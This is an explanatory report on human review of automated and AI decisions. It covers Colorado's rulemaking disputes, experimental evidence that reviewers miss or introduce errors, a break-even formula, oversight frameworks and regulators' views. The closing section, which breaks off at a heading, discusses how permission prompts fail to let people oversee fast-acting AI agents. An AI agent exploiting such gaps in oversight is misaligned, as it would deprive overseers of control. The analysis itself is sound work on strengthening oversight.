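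The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, made a related complaint about an interim draft of 6 October, which presumed that an output had influenced a decision whenever the decision-maker had reviewed the output and the outcome was consistent with it. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argued on the Chamber's behalf that this presumption weakens the incentive to conduct human review. The Chamber also argued that it confused correlation with causation, since a trained reviewer may independently reach the same answer as an accurate tool.

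The Chamber is right about single decisions. Suppose a careful manager and a tool each make the correct yes-or-no decision 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will both be right in 81% of cases and both wrong in 1%, so they will agree 82% of the time. A manager who copies the tool will agree 100% of the time. One instance of agreement therefore barely helps distinguish a careful manager from one who copies the tool.

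Twenty decisions in a row are much more informative, because the careful manager would agree with the tool in all twenty only about 2% of the time (0.82 to the twentieth power). Real mistakes are rarely independent, since an odd CV may mislead both the manager and the software, so honest agreement will often be more common than this. Even so, a long record without any disagreement deserves an explanation. Under the adopted rule, as Staney quotes it, seeing the output is enough to raise the presumption, and deciding against the output helps to rebut it. This could tempt a company to overrule its software occasionally just to have an example on file, harming any candidate the software had rightly preferred.

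The Department had already given businesses some of what they wanted. In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) invited comments on how to define material influence, and the draft offered two standards. As the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* described them, the first covered any output with more than a "trifling" effect, while the second required the output to be a "substantial factor". The legal blog Byte Back (2026) judged that the second standard would make it easier for companies to argue that they fell outside the Act. The Chamber asked for the second standard, and the October draft adopted it.

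Some companies still thought the threshold was too low. The technology trade group CCIA (2026) had pointed out in July that the Act's wording covers far more tools than California's, which covers only those that replace or substantially replace human decision-making. But the legislature chose the Act's wording, and the Department could only interpret it.

The Act requires the later review to be done by a trained person with authority to override the decision, who must also consider primary evidence and not default to the output. The Chamber said the draft rules went further than the Act, but it mentioned only the training and authority requirements. A rule that explains how to meet the other two does not go beyond the Act. The Chamber's complaint about timing is stronger. It asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations, and noted that the Department had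 published no estimate of compliance costs. Companies are getting about six weeks from adoption, though the court's pause may give them longer.

Another dispute is over whether applicants should see their scores. The October draft entitled them to see their final score or rank. The Chamber wanted to disclose only the categories of data used to produce it, arguing that people could use scores to work out how a proprietary model operates. One applicant's score would reveal very little about a model, although thousands might reveal more. Without her score, an applicant with excellent references can't tell that the software ranked her near the bottom, which may be her best reason for requesting a review.

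Consumer advocates pressed in the opposite direction. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington, had submitted its *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for the Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Acts* (2026) with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's group Fairplay, welcoming the decision to write rules. In October all three called for stronger rules, and EPIC sent one of its lawyers to testify at the public hearing. Their concern has some basis in how the Act works. A company that wrongly decides its tool had no material influence sends no disclosure, so the people it rejected won't know they could have asked for a review. This will happen more often if the rebuttal is easier to make.

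Neither state has yet tested its definition on real cases, and experiments on human reviewers show that a review can satisfy every item on Colorado's list and still miss the error. But both definitions do consider what the reviewer did. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights similarly found in September 2026 that the mere presence of a human in a decision is not enough. If ministers use their power to define "meaningful" involvement, Colorado's list of time, expertise, authority and independent analysis would be a practical starting point.

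## Do human reviewers catch the errors they are there to catch?

A law that requires human review assumes that the reviewer will notice when the software is wrong. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) compared this assumption with research on how people use algorithms. He surveyed 41 laws, bills, official guidelines and documents about risk-scoring tools from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Another 14 stressed that officials remain free to depart from the software's advice, and seven asked for "meaningful" human input. None of the seven defined "meaningful" in any detail, though Colorado has since tried to.

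Green argued that people can't reliably do the job these policies give them, because officials in courts and welfare offices can already overrule their software but tend to do so in the wrong cases. He also argued that requiring human oversight lends legitimacy to flawed systems. An agency can promote an algorithm as more accurate than its staff, then cite the staff as a safeguard when critics object. Austria's employment service, for example, praised its algorithm's objectivity and precision but also described it as only a "second opinion".

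Requiring human review can also shift blame to junior staff. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial-recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. He and the vendors also had more say than any detective over whether the police used it.

Green's claim about legitimacy depends partly on his claim about reviewers' ability to catch errors. If they caught most errors, the public would have good reason to feel reassured, although Green thinks managers would still find it easier to escape blame. Most of his evidence predates the spread of generative AI, so newer experiments help test whether he was right about reviewers.

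### Assisted people and the machine alone

Many experiments test whether people do better with AI than without it, which matters to a hospital deciding whether to give its doctors an AI system. But a legislator deciding whether to require a person to check the system's output needs to know whether the person and the system together do better than the system alone, and the two comparisons can have different results.

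*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation (how widely individual scores spread). People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64, but fell short of the better of the two alone, person or AI, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination outperformed both when people were more accurate than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Compared with the better of the two alone, the combination also did worse on decisions and better on creative tasks, such as writing.

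*Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on the supervision of advanced AI, notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023. For a while, this suggested that the shortfall might be disappearing.

The newest evidence, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), shows the same shortfall. It used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis, and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations above people alone, but 0.35 below whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the typical person working with AI would outscore about 70% of unassisted people, but only about 36% of the results that the better of the two achieved alone.

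Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone, and the researchers checked just 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process. Results varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular job. Since the person sometimes did better than the AI, a shortfall doesn't always mean that a reviewer made the AI's work worse.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin conditions. They first answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, an AI system that cites passages from medical guidelines and textbooks, and could change their own. Of 736 answers, they got 215 wrong alone and 128 wrong after seeing CORA's. CORA was wrong in 92 cases, so accepting all its answers would have led to 36 fewer errors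 than letting the assisted physicians decide.

Randomised trials with other systems support the same conclusion, though less clearly. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two trials of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. In the first, from 2024, access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well by itself. In the second, from 2025, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks than doctors without it, but they took longer and did not clearly outperform the model alone.

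In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tried to make AI more of a partner to 70 clinicians. According to *AI Consilium*, the clinicians improved whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, but again the combination was not clearly better than the AI alone. Trials this small can miss an advantage, however. Written cases also put doctors at a disadvantage, because in a clinic they may learn something that isn't in the file by examining the patient or asking another question.

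### Bail, hiring and child protection

Public officials often have information that their software lacks, but many use it badly. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city who decided whether to release defendants before trial. An algorithm gave the judges a risk score and a recommendation. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), the judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

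It is hard to tell whether those overrides were mistakes, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if free. The court assigned cases to judges almost at random, and lenient judges released the kinds of defendants that strict judges detained. Angelova and colleagues used this to estimate how the detained defendants would have behaved. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge didn't look worse just for being more lenient.

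On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges chose their overrides no better than chance, and 90% did worse than the algorithm. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. These judges had about as much experience as their colleagues but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they reported giving more weight to mental health, substance abuse and defendants' finances, which the algorithm did not consider. The weaker judges reported giving more weight to demographic factors such as race.

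The weaker judges also overreacted to unrelated events. They detained more low-risk defendants just after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

Reviewers can also fail to correct a bias they know about. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024). Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

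One group of 460 worked without AI. A second group of 474 received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The remaining 477 received advice from a "generic" AI that used both. It gave better grades to men and, to a lesser extent, to Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the discriminatory advice as often as the fair advice. Those without AI somewhat favoured women. That preference disappeared among those using the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women among those using the generic AI. But the professionals often overruled the AI. Even when it graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that the main problem was algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's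 advice, rather than automation bias. The professionals overruled the AI partly to suit their own preferences, so their overrides did not cancel out its bias.

The experiment rewarded good predictions but not fairness, so it may understate how well people could do if their employer asked them to look for discrimination. But many real workplaces offer similar incentives. In follow-up interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of what was fair.

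The most encouraging result comes from child protection. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) report a randomised trial (n = 4,681) in a US county where teams of about five social workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For randomly selected families, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the risk of a child's removal into foster care. They consulted it in at least 73% of those decisions. Children in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall.

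The teams of social workers considered more than the algorithm's risk score, which was based on a family's past records. They also considered the new allegation, recent changes at home and whether a visit was likely to help. Notes from their meetings suggest that having the score let them concentrate on these questions. The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, because that would have been illegal and impractical. Grimon and Mills instead used the data to estimate how the algorithm would have done by itself, and found that the teams with the tool probably did better.

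This result limits Green's first claim. People can improve on a system when they have relevant information that the system lacks and a reason to use it. A bank officer who can phone the decorator and ask what she earns is in this position.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the best-documented reason that reviewers miss errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

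Training doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 14 percentage points lower than those who received error-free advice. The scores cover all six cases, so if the three sound recommendations worked equally well in both groups, the loss on the three flawed ones was about 28 points. The trial can't show how much the course helped, because every participant took it.

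Evidence that seems to support an answer can make a reviewer less careful. Chanda and colleagues looked at the 48 cases in which a physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. The physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of CORA's citations supported its answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. A cited passage can be about the right disease without establishing the answer, and the physicians did not reliably notice the difference. The sample is small and the researchers did not vary the citations experimentally, but the gap is large.

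Findings on whether explanations help people use AI appear to conflict. Green reported that explanations do not help people use algorithmic predictions well and can increase their trust in wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that AI improved people's performance more when it gave an explanation. These findings can both be true if explanations make people follow the AI more often and the AI is usually right, because people's average score will then rise even if they catch fewer of its errors.

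A second cause is that attention fades when errors are rare. A bank officer who spends five minutes on each loan file gets through 12 an hour. If 1% of the recommendations are wrong, she will see about one error every eight hours, and nothing will distinguish it from the other 99 files. In her 1983 essay "Ironies of Automation", which Green cites, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge drew on vigilance experiments to argue that even a highly motivated person can't effectively watch a source of information for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. People who approve an AI agent's actions one after another face a similar strain.

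Many experiments avoid this problem by making errors common. The planted error rate was 30% in the later mammograms and 50% in the Pakistani trial. Reviewers in ordinary work, where most outputs are correct, may well catch a smaller share of errors than the participants did.

The irony in Bainbridge's title is that designers automate a task because people do it less reliably than a machine, then ask the same people to check the machine. Checking can be harder than doing the task, since the reviewer may have to judge an answer she could not have produced herself. Bainbridge also warned that skills deteriorate without practice. An operator who rarely does the job by hand will be rusty when the machine fails, which is likely to be on an unusually difficult case.

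Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, found some clinical evidence of this loss of skill at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in workload or in the mix of patients could account for part of the fall. If the effect is real, a hospital can't assume that doctors who were good enough to check the system when it arrived will still be good enough a few years later.

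### When review reduces errors

Reviewers both remove errors and introduce them. Let *e* be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overturns. After review, the error rate is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

The first term is the errors she leaves in place and the second is the errors she adds. Review therefore reduces errors only if

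e·c > (1 − e)·f

Suppose a reviewer corrects 40% of errors and overturns only 2% of correct outputs. The table shows what happens to 10,000 cases.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Errors before review | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 800 | 160 | 1,360 |
| 5% | 500 | 200 | 190 | 490 |
| 1% | 100 | 40 | 198 | 258 |

A reviewer who helps with a poor system does harm with a good one, because a good system gives her fewer errors to correct and more correct outputs to spoil. Rearranging the condition gives the break-even error rate, e = f/(c + f), which is about 4.8% here. Just above that rate, the benefit is tiny. At 5%, with five minutes per file, the bank would pay for about 830 hours of work to prevent ten errors.

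In the dermatology study, CORA was wrong in 92 of 736 cases, so *e* was 12.5%. The physicians ended with the right answer in 31 of those 92 cases, so *c* was about 34%. They ended with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases that CORA had got right, so *f* was about 10%. At these rates, review would reduce errors only if the system were wrong more than about 24% of the time. When Chanda and colleagues ran CORA on GPT-5, a stronger model than the one the physicians used, it was wrong on 7% of a larger set of questions.

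Automation bias explains only part of that result, since trusting the system too little did at least as much damage as trusting it too much. In 61 of the 67 cases, the physician started with a wrong answer and didn't switch to CORA's correct one.

The problem may be greater with more accurate systems. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with AI assistance. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of them, or 2.3%. The pathologists confirmed or reached the correct diagnosis in 4,804, which apparently leaves 460 that were wrong. If so, they must have rejected at least 340 correct predictions. The AI still helped the pathologists, who changed 477 wrong diagnoses to correct ones, but their final diagnoses would have been less accurate than its predictions.

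The formula also shows why more disagreement isn't necessarily better. A reviewer who accepts everything has a *c* and an *f* of zero, so she neither helps nor harms. Pressing her to disagree more often will probably raise both rates. Whether this helps depends on which rises more and on how often the system is wrong.

The table assumes that *c* and *f* stay the same as the system improves. If attention fades when errors are rare, *c* will fall and the result at 1% will be even worse. But a reviewer who learns that the system is nearly always right may overturn fewer correct outputs.

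Organisations also need to know the right answer before they can calculate either rate. That is feasible for a misread bank statement, but much harder for a hiring decision. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that people disagree about what a fair outcome would be, so it is hard to prove that the software unduly swayed a reviewer. The paper suggests that for now courts would have to rely on expert testimony.

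Finally, the calculation treats every error as equally costly. If each error that the reviewer corrects would have cost A, and each one that she introduces costs B, review is worthwhile (before counting her time) only if

e·c·A > (1 − e)·f·B

Suppose a cancer-screening system wrongly clears 100 patients in 10,000. A radiologist reviewing its results catches 40 of the missed tumours but sends 198 healthy people for unnecessary scans. As the table shows, the review raises the number of errors from 100 to 258. The review is still worthwhile if a missed tumour is more than about five times as bad as an unnecessary scan, and most patients would consider it far worse than that.

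Human review can also do more harm than good when some errors cost more than others. Suppose the bank's system is wrong 5% of the time, and its officers approve 200 good applicants the system would have refused, but also 190 people who will default. If the bank earns 500 on a good loan and loses 5,000 on a default, review gains it 100,000 and costs it 950,000. The decorator would weigh the losses differently, because a refusal that costs the bank 500 in profit could leave her without the van she needs for work. If a law lets the bank decide whether review is worthwhile, the bank will naturally consider its own losses first.

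Even where review removes most errors, the system may not be good enough to use. This is why Green wants public agencies to justify an algorithm before they adopt it, whatever human oversight they promise. By the Detroit police chief's figure, 96 of every 100 facial-recognition matches are false. If detectives rejected 90% of the false matches and never rejected a true one, they would wrongly confirm about ten matches along with the four true ones. About 70% of the people they identified would be innocent.

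## What makes human oversight work better?

Checking for errors is only one reason to involve a person. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) identifies nine roles that lawmakers may have in mind, and finds that lawmakers rarely say which they want. The person may be there to correct the system, take over in an emergency, give reasons for decisions, treat the people affected with dignity, or bear responsibility. The person may also be there to slow the process down, preserve a job, help users deal with the system, or simply show that somebody was involved.

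One person can rarely fill every oversight role because the roles conflict. A bank officer who corrects errors has to look for signs that a refusal is wrong, but if she also explains refusals to customers, she gets used to defending them. If she could lose her job over a default, she has a reason to turn down doubtful applicants whatever the evidence. A law may give her the job of slowing decisions down while her manager counts the files she finishes. She would also have to stop reading individual files and look at the refusal rate to notice that the whole system has gone wrong.

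Several of these roles serve purposes other than accuracy. The break-even formula for human review measures only how well a reviewer corrects errors. A reviewer who adds more errors than she removes might still be worth having if applicants have a strong interest in putting their case to a person. But a law with that aim should state it, because otherwise nobody can assess how well reviewers fulfill it.

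A person can also make a decision seem more legitimate without improving it. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people considered legal decisions less legitimate the more AI was involved. However, who or what decided mattered far less to them than whether the data had been gathered for that decision or compiled by a third party.

Correcting errors can still matter a great deal. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to detect benefit fraud. Without human involvement, it sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often didn't check, charged those who failed to reply, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found an error rate of 93%, compared with 44% when a person had reviewed the case. The gap is large, but this isn't a clean test because the reviewed cases may have differed from the others. After a class-action lawsuit,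 the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud. At a 44% error rate, the agency would still accuse nearly four innocent people for every five guilty ones.

### Five conditions

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) draw on computer science, psychology, philosophy and law to propose a framework for human oversight. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and distinguish three levels of ambition. The least demanding is handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. Error detection requires the person to recognise a bad output and decide whether to override it. Synergy requires the person to override wrong outputs and leave right ones alone, well enough that the person and the system together do better than either would alone. Most experiments on human review have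 found that people fall short of synergy. Some uses don't require it, such as a bank that only needs someone to process applications by hand when its scanner breaks.

At every level, the overseer has to monitor the system and intervene when necessary. The framework gives three conditions for monitoring and two for intervening.

| Condition | What it requires | How it could fail at the bank |
|---|---|---|
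| Information availability | The relevant evidence reaches the overseer in time | The officer sees the income figure but not the bank statement it came from |
| Information detection | She notices the evidence | The warning about a misread figure is one of 200 alerts that morning |
| Information interpretation | She understands what it means | She thinks "low confidence" describes the applicant, when it describes the scan |
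| Oversight capability | She has the authority, skill and willingness to act | She assumes that a colleague is responsible for scanning errors |
| Intervention feasibility | A suitable action is available and practical | Reversing a refusal takes 40 minutes, and she has 12 files an hour to finish |

If any one condition fails, meeting the others may not help. For example, training an officer to interpret scores will achieve little if she can't reverse a refusal. If each of the five conditions holds in 90% of cases, and the failures are independent, all five hold in only 59% (0.9 to the fifth power).

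In 1979, misleading instruments at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant led staff responding to a mechanical failure to mistakenly uncover the reactor core, which partly melted. Crootof and colleagues recount that the instruments showed a valve was closed when it was open, and that no instrument showed whether water covered the core. More attentive staff would still have had to rely on these instruments.

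Gaube and colleagues recommend at least three layers of oversight. One person corrects individual outputs in real time, another looks for trends and can have the system redesigned or retrained, and a compliance officer enforces laws and contracts. Someone who corrects ten misread incomes in a week, for example, should be able to report the problem to a person who can replace the scanner.

The researchers also produced a template for documenting who oversees what, and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found a risk that two official overseers would each leave the work to the other. They did not measure whether organisations that use the template have fewer failures.

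### Measures for reviewers

A reviewer can write down her own judgment before she sees the system's output. Green cites experiments in which this improved decisions because it forced people to think about the case. But in the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, where every physician answered first, those who started with a wrong answer often failed to adopt the AI's correct one. Judging first seems to keep people from relying too much on the system, but not from being overconfident in their own answers. It also saves no time, because the reviewer has to do the whole task herself.

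An organisation can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting known ones. At airports, software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices. Researchers have used planted errors to expose automation bias among radiologists and among physicians in Pakistan, so the method works as a measurement. That doesn't show that it makes reviewers catch more of the real errors, though it might, by making errors less rare. If 1% of the bank's files are wrong and it plants errors in another 2%, an officer meets an error about every three hours instead of every eight.

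The bank would need to plant a lot of errors to learn much about one officer. If she catches 12 out of 20, her score is 60%, but her true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. If she catches 60 out of 100, the range narrows to between 50% and 70%. The bank should also count the correct outputs that she overturns, since an officer who rejects everything would get a perfect score on the planted errors. It must also withdraw the planted files before any letters go out. The method suits errors that show up in a single file, such as a misplaced decimal point, but not bias.

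One reason to limit caseloads is the evidence that attention fades. Gaube and colleagues also warn that productivity targets can reward reviewers for accepting outputs quickly. Neither point establishes how many files are too many. A bank could find out by giving some officers 12 files an hour and others six, and comparing how many planted errors they catch. The results would help the bank judge whether halving the caseload is worth doubling the review time, from about 830 hours a month to 1,660 for its 10,000 applications.

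Having people review only the cases a system marks as uncertain can cost less and work better than having them review everything, provided that those cases are more likely to contain errors. In the earlier example, the system makes 500 errors in 10,000 applications, and officers correct 40% of the errors they review but overturn 2% of correct outputs. Reviewing every application leaves 490 errors. If the system marks 1,000 applications as uncertain and these contain 300 of the errors, officers who review only those will correct 120 errors and introduce 14, leaving 394 after a tenth of the work. But if the system's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, the 1,000 marked applications will contain only about 50 errors, and the officers will correct 20 and introduce 19, leaving 499.

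The Google researchers' consistency test showed that current language models are often confident when they are wrong, and this method would never send those errors to a reviewer. A bank that uses the method should also have its officers check a random sample of the confident decisions to estimate how many errors it misses.

Recording overrides takes little effort and is increasingly expected. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, published a consultation report on AI in June 2026. It describes institutions that track when staff override AI recommendations, use the patterns to improve the system and the oversight, and reward staff for the quality of their reviews. These institutions investigate staff who approve everything, as well as staff who override so often that the AI may be faulty. The FSB presents these as sound practices but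 does not report trials of them.

Override records can mislead. In the bail study, they would have shown active judges exercising their discretion. Only data on what defendants did after release showed that most of those judges did worse than the algorithm. Requiring paperwork only for overrides also gives busy reviewers one more reason to accept the algorithm's output. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania requires staff to justify overrides in writing and get a supervisor's approval, a measure that Green thought researchers should evaluate. Asking reviewers for written reasons in a random share of the cases where they accept the output would reduce the pressure to agree.

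### Overseeing the institution

Green doubts that better training and design can fully repair human oversight. He proposes a two-stage process in which public agencies would have to justify an algorithm before using it for high-stakes decisions.

In the first stage, the agency writes a report on whether the algorithm is appropriate. Green would ban some uses, such as police facial recognition, however accurate the system is. For other uses, the agency considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Checking whether a claimant's income falls below a fixed limit needs little discretion, but deciding whether to take a child into care needs a great deal because officials have to weigh conflicting aims. An algorithm is trustworthy if it is transparent and has passed rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness, and the standard is higher for decisions with higher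 stakes.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | Rely mainly on the algorithm, since too much human involvement could make decisions worse | Leave the decision to people, unless tests show that the algorithm helps them |
| **Untrustworthy algorithm** | Leave the decision to people, unless tests show that the algorithm helps them | Leave the decision to people alone |

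If the agency plans to have staff oversee the algorithm, the report must include evidence that they can do so effectively. A promise that an official will review every case would not be enough. In the second stage, the agency publishes the report, and it may not use the algorithm until the public has reviewed and approved it.

Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford who worked on *Keeping an Eye on AI*, agrees that agencies should test their overseers, and adds controls that continue after launch. Democracies hold elections, divide power and let citizens go to court because officials may be incompetent or self-interested, and these precautions give people grounds to trust the government. Laux would treat the overseers of AI the same way, an approach he calls "institutionalised distrust". His six principles are justification, limited terms for auditors, collective decisions, limits on each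 institution's power, a right to challenge decisions, and transparency.

These principles involve trade-offs. Laux suggests rotating auditors because an auditor who hopes for repeat business may be lenient with a client, but rotation also removes people who have learned how a system works. Groups can cancel out individual errors or amplify them. Laux considers two people too few to gain much from pooling their judgments, which gives reason to doubt that the EU's two-person rule for biometric matches will improve accuracy much. He also warns that a written justification can create false certainty when people disagree about which outcome is fair.

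Institutional review is slow, and delay can do harm. If a year-long public review had held back the child-protection tool that Grimon and Mills tested, some children would probably have been hurt as a result. Systems also change, so an agency might need a new review for each version.

Even a brief review can catch the worst failures. At MIDAS's error rate, an official who checked 50 of its fraud findings by hand would probably have found about 46 wrong. Michigan later reversed 44,000 cases and refunded $21 million.

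A more serious objection is that approving a system does not help the person it misjudges. A public hearing about the bank's software would not have corrected the decorator's income. But Green rejects simply removing human oversight, and Laux's right to challenge decisions would give the decorator an appeal. Their proposals would make an institution prove that its individual checks work, which requires the kind of measurement that planted errors provide.

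### Who takes the blame

The researcher M.C. Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over the system. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Crootof and colleagues explain that blaming this person protects the technology and the people who designed, bought or deployed it, some of whom may have been better placed to prevent the accident.

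Their clearest example is the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS John S. McCain and another vessel, which killed ten sailors. The destroyer's new navigation system was prone to errors, so the captain used it in manual mode. He did not know that this removed several safeguards and let sailors transfer the steering from one station to another without realising it. The screen showed which station had control, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed the wrong station was steering. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers.

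Crootof and colleagues would hold an operator responsible if she had the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. The captain lacked the information. By the same standard, a bank that gives its officer 30 seconds per file should be held responsible for the errors she misses.

*Humans Outside the Loop* (2024), an article in the Yale Journal of Law & Technology, proposes shifting legal liability from the humans in the loop to those outside it. Developers and deployers can change a confusing screen or an impossible workload, which an officer usually can't. But the officer should still bear some responsibility, because someone who never answers for her decisions has less reason to make them carefully.

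An essay published by AIhub points out that operators quietly correct a system's mistakes, and the system gets the credit for being reliable. A record of overrides would make this work visible and show managers how much worse the system would perform if they cut the operators.

The phrase "human in the loop" can obscure who controls what. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare its use to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. They trace the loop to remote-controlled machines, in which sensors send information to an operator, who sends instructions back. But in everyday speech, keeping someone "in the loop" only means keeping them informed. A company can use the phrase for a person who receives reports and never changes anything, and readers will assume she is in control. The law can encourage this, since the GDPR's restrictions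 on automated decisions apply only to those made "solely" by machine.

Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what effect the human is supposed to have on decisions and what evidence there is of that effect. If there is no evident effect, they consider the claim of human oversight likely to be humanwashing. This is a good test of claims that human review makes a system safer or more accurate. It is too strict for someone whose job is to listen to applicants and explain decisions to them, who may do that well without changing any outcome. The paper is an argument about language and doesn't measure how common humanwashing is.

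### Why financial regulators want overall accountability

*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in May 2026, executives from the Bank of England and the FSB warned that having a human in the loop to check individual outputs does not adequately manage the risks of generative AI. They want financial institutions to make someone responsible for the integrity of the entire process, as the institutions would have done before introducing AI.

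An executive in charge of lending can act on problems that a reviewer can only report. She can replace the scanner, hire more officers or withdraw the software. If she answers for the results, she also has a reason to find out whether her reviewers catch errors.

The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables Feb 2026* (2026) reports that banks were finding individual checks harder to sustain and saw AI agents as a challenge to the whole idea of a human in the loop. Several wanted risk management to put more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. These are the views of firms that would save money if regulators expected fewer manual checks.

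The FSB report says that human approval of every decision may still be appropriate where accuracy matters more than speed, such as when approving a health insurance claim. It defines meaningful oversight as requiring enough "ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". The report also accepts that machines may do most of the monitoring in some cases, but institutions and individuals remain accountable even then.

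An official at the European Banking Authority, an EU regulator, told Insurance Journal (*Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs*, 2026) that bankers must always be able to explain to customers and regulators how they are using AI. A bank could do this without checking every output, but an executive who can't explain the system would struggle to take responsibility for it.

Overall accountability also requires regulators to say what they expect of the person in charge. Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, argued in November that AI exposes a gap in senior managers' accountability, and that recent findings on good practice from the Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator, did little to clarify its expectations. Without clearer expectations, the moral crumple zone could move up the hierarchy to an executive who takes the blame for a model that her bank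 bought from another company and cannot inspect.

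## How can people oversee AI agents that act faster than they can check?

A loan officer who checks an AI system's output makes one decision per file, but an AI agent takes a long series of actions, each of which may depend on earlier ones. If a bank told an agent to clear a backlog of loan applications, the agent might open thousands of documents, search several databases, send emails and change customer records before anyone saw a finished result. Many agents keep a human in the loop with permission prompts, in which the agent pauses, shows the action it proposes and waits for the user to approve or refuse it.

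Having a person approve each request works for an agent that asks five times a day. But nobody can consider hundreds of requests a day, and an agent that makes that many also writes plans, commands and intermediate results faster than a person can read them. The approver is also usually the person who assigned the task. She wants the task finished and often has other work, and every refusal delays her.

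### How often users approve

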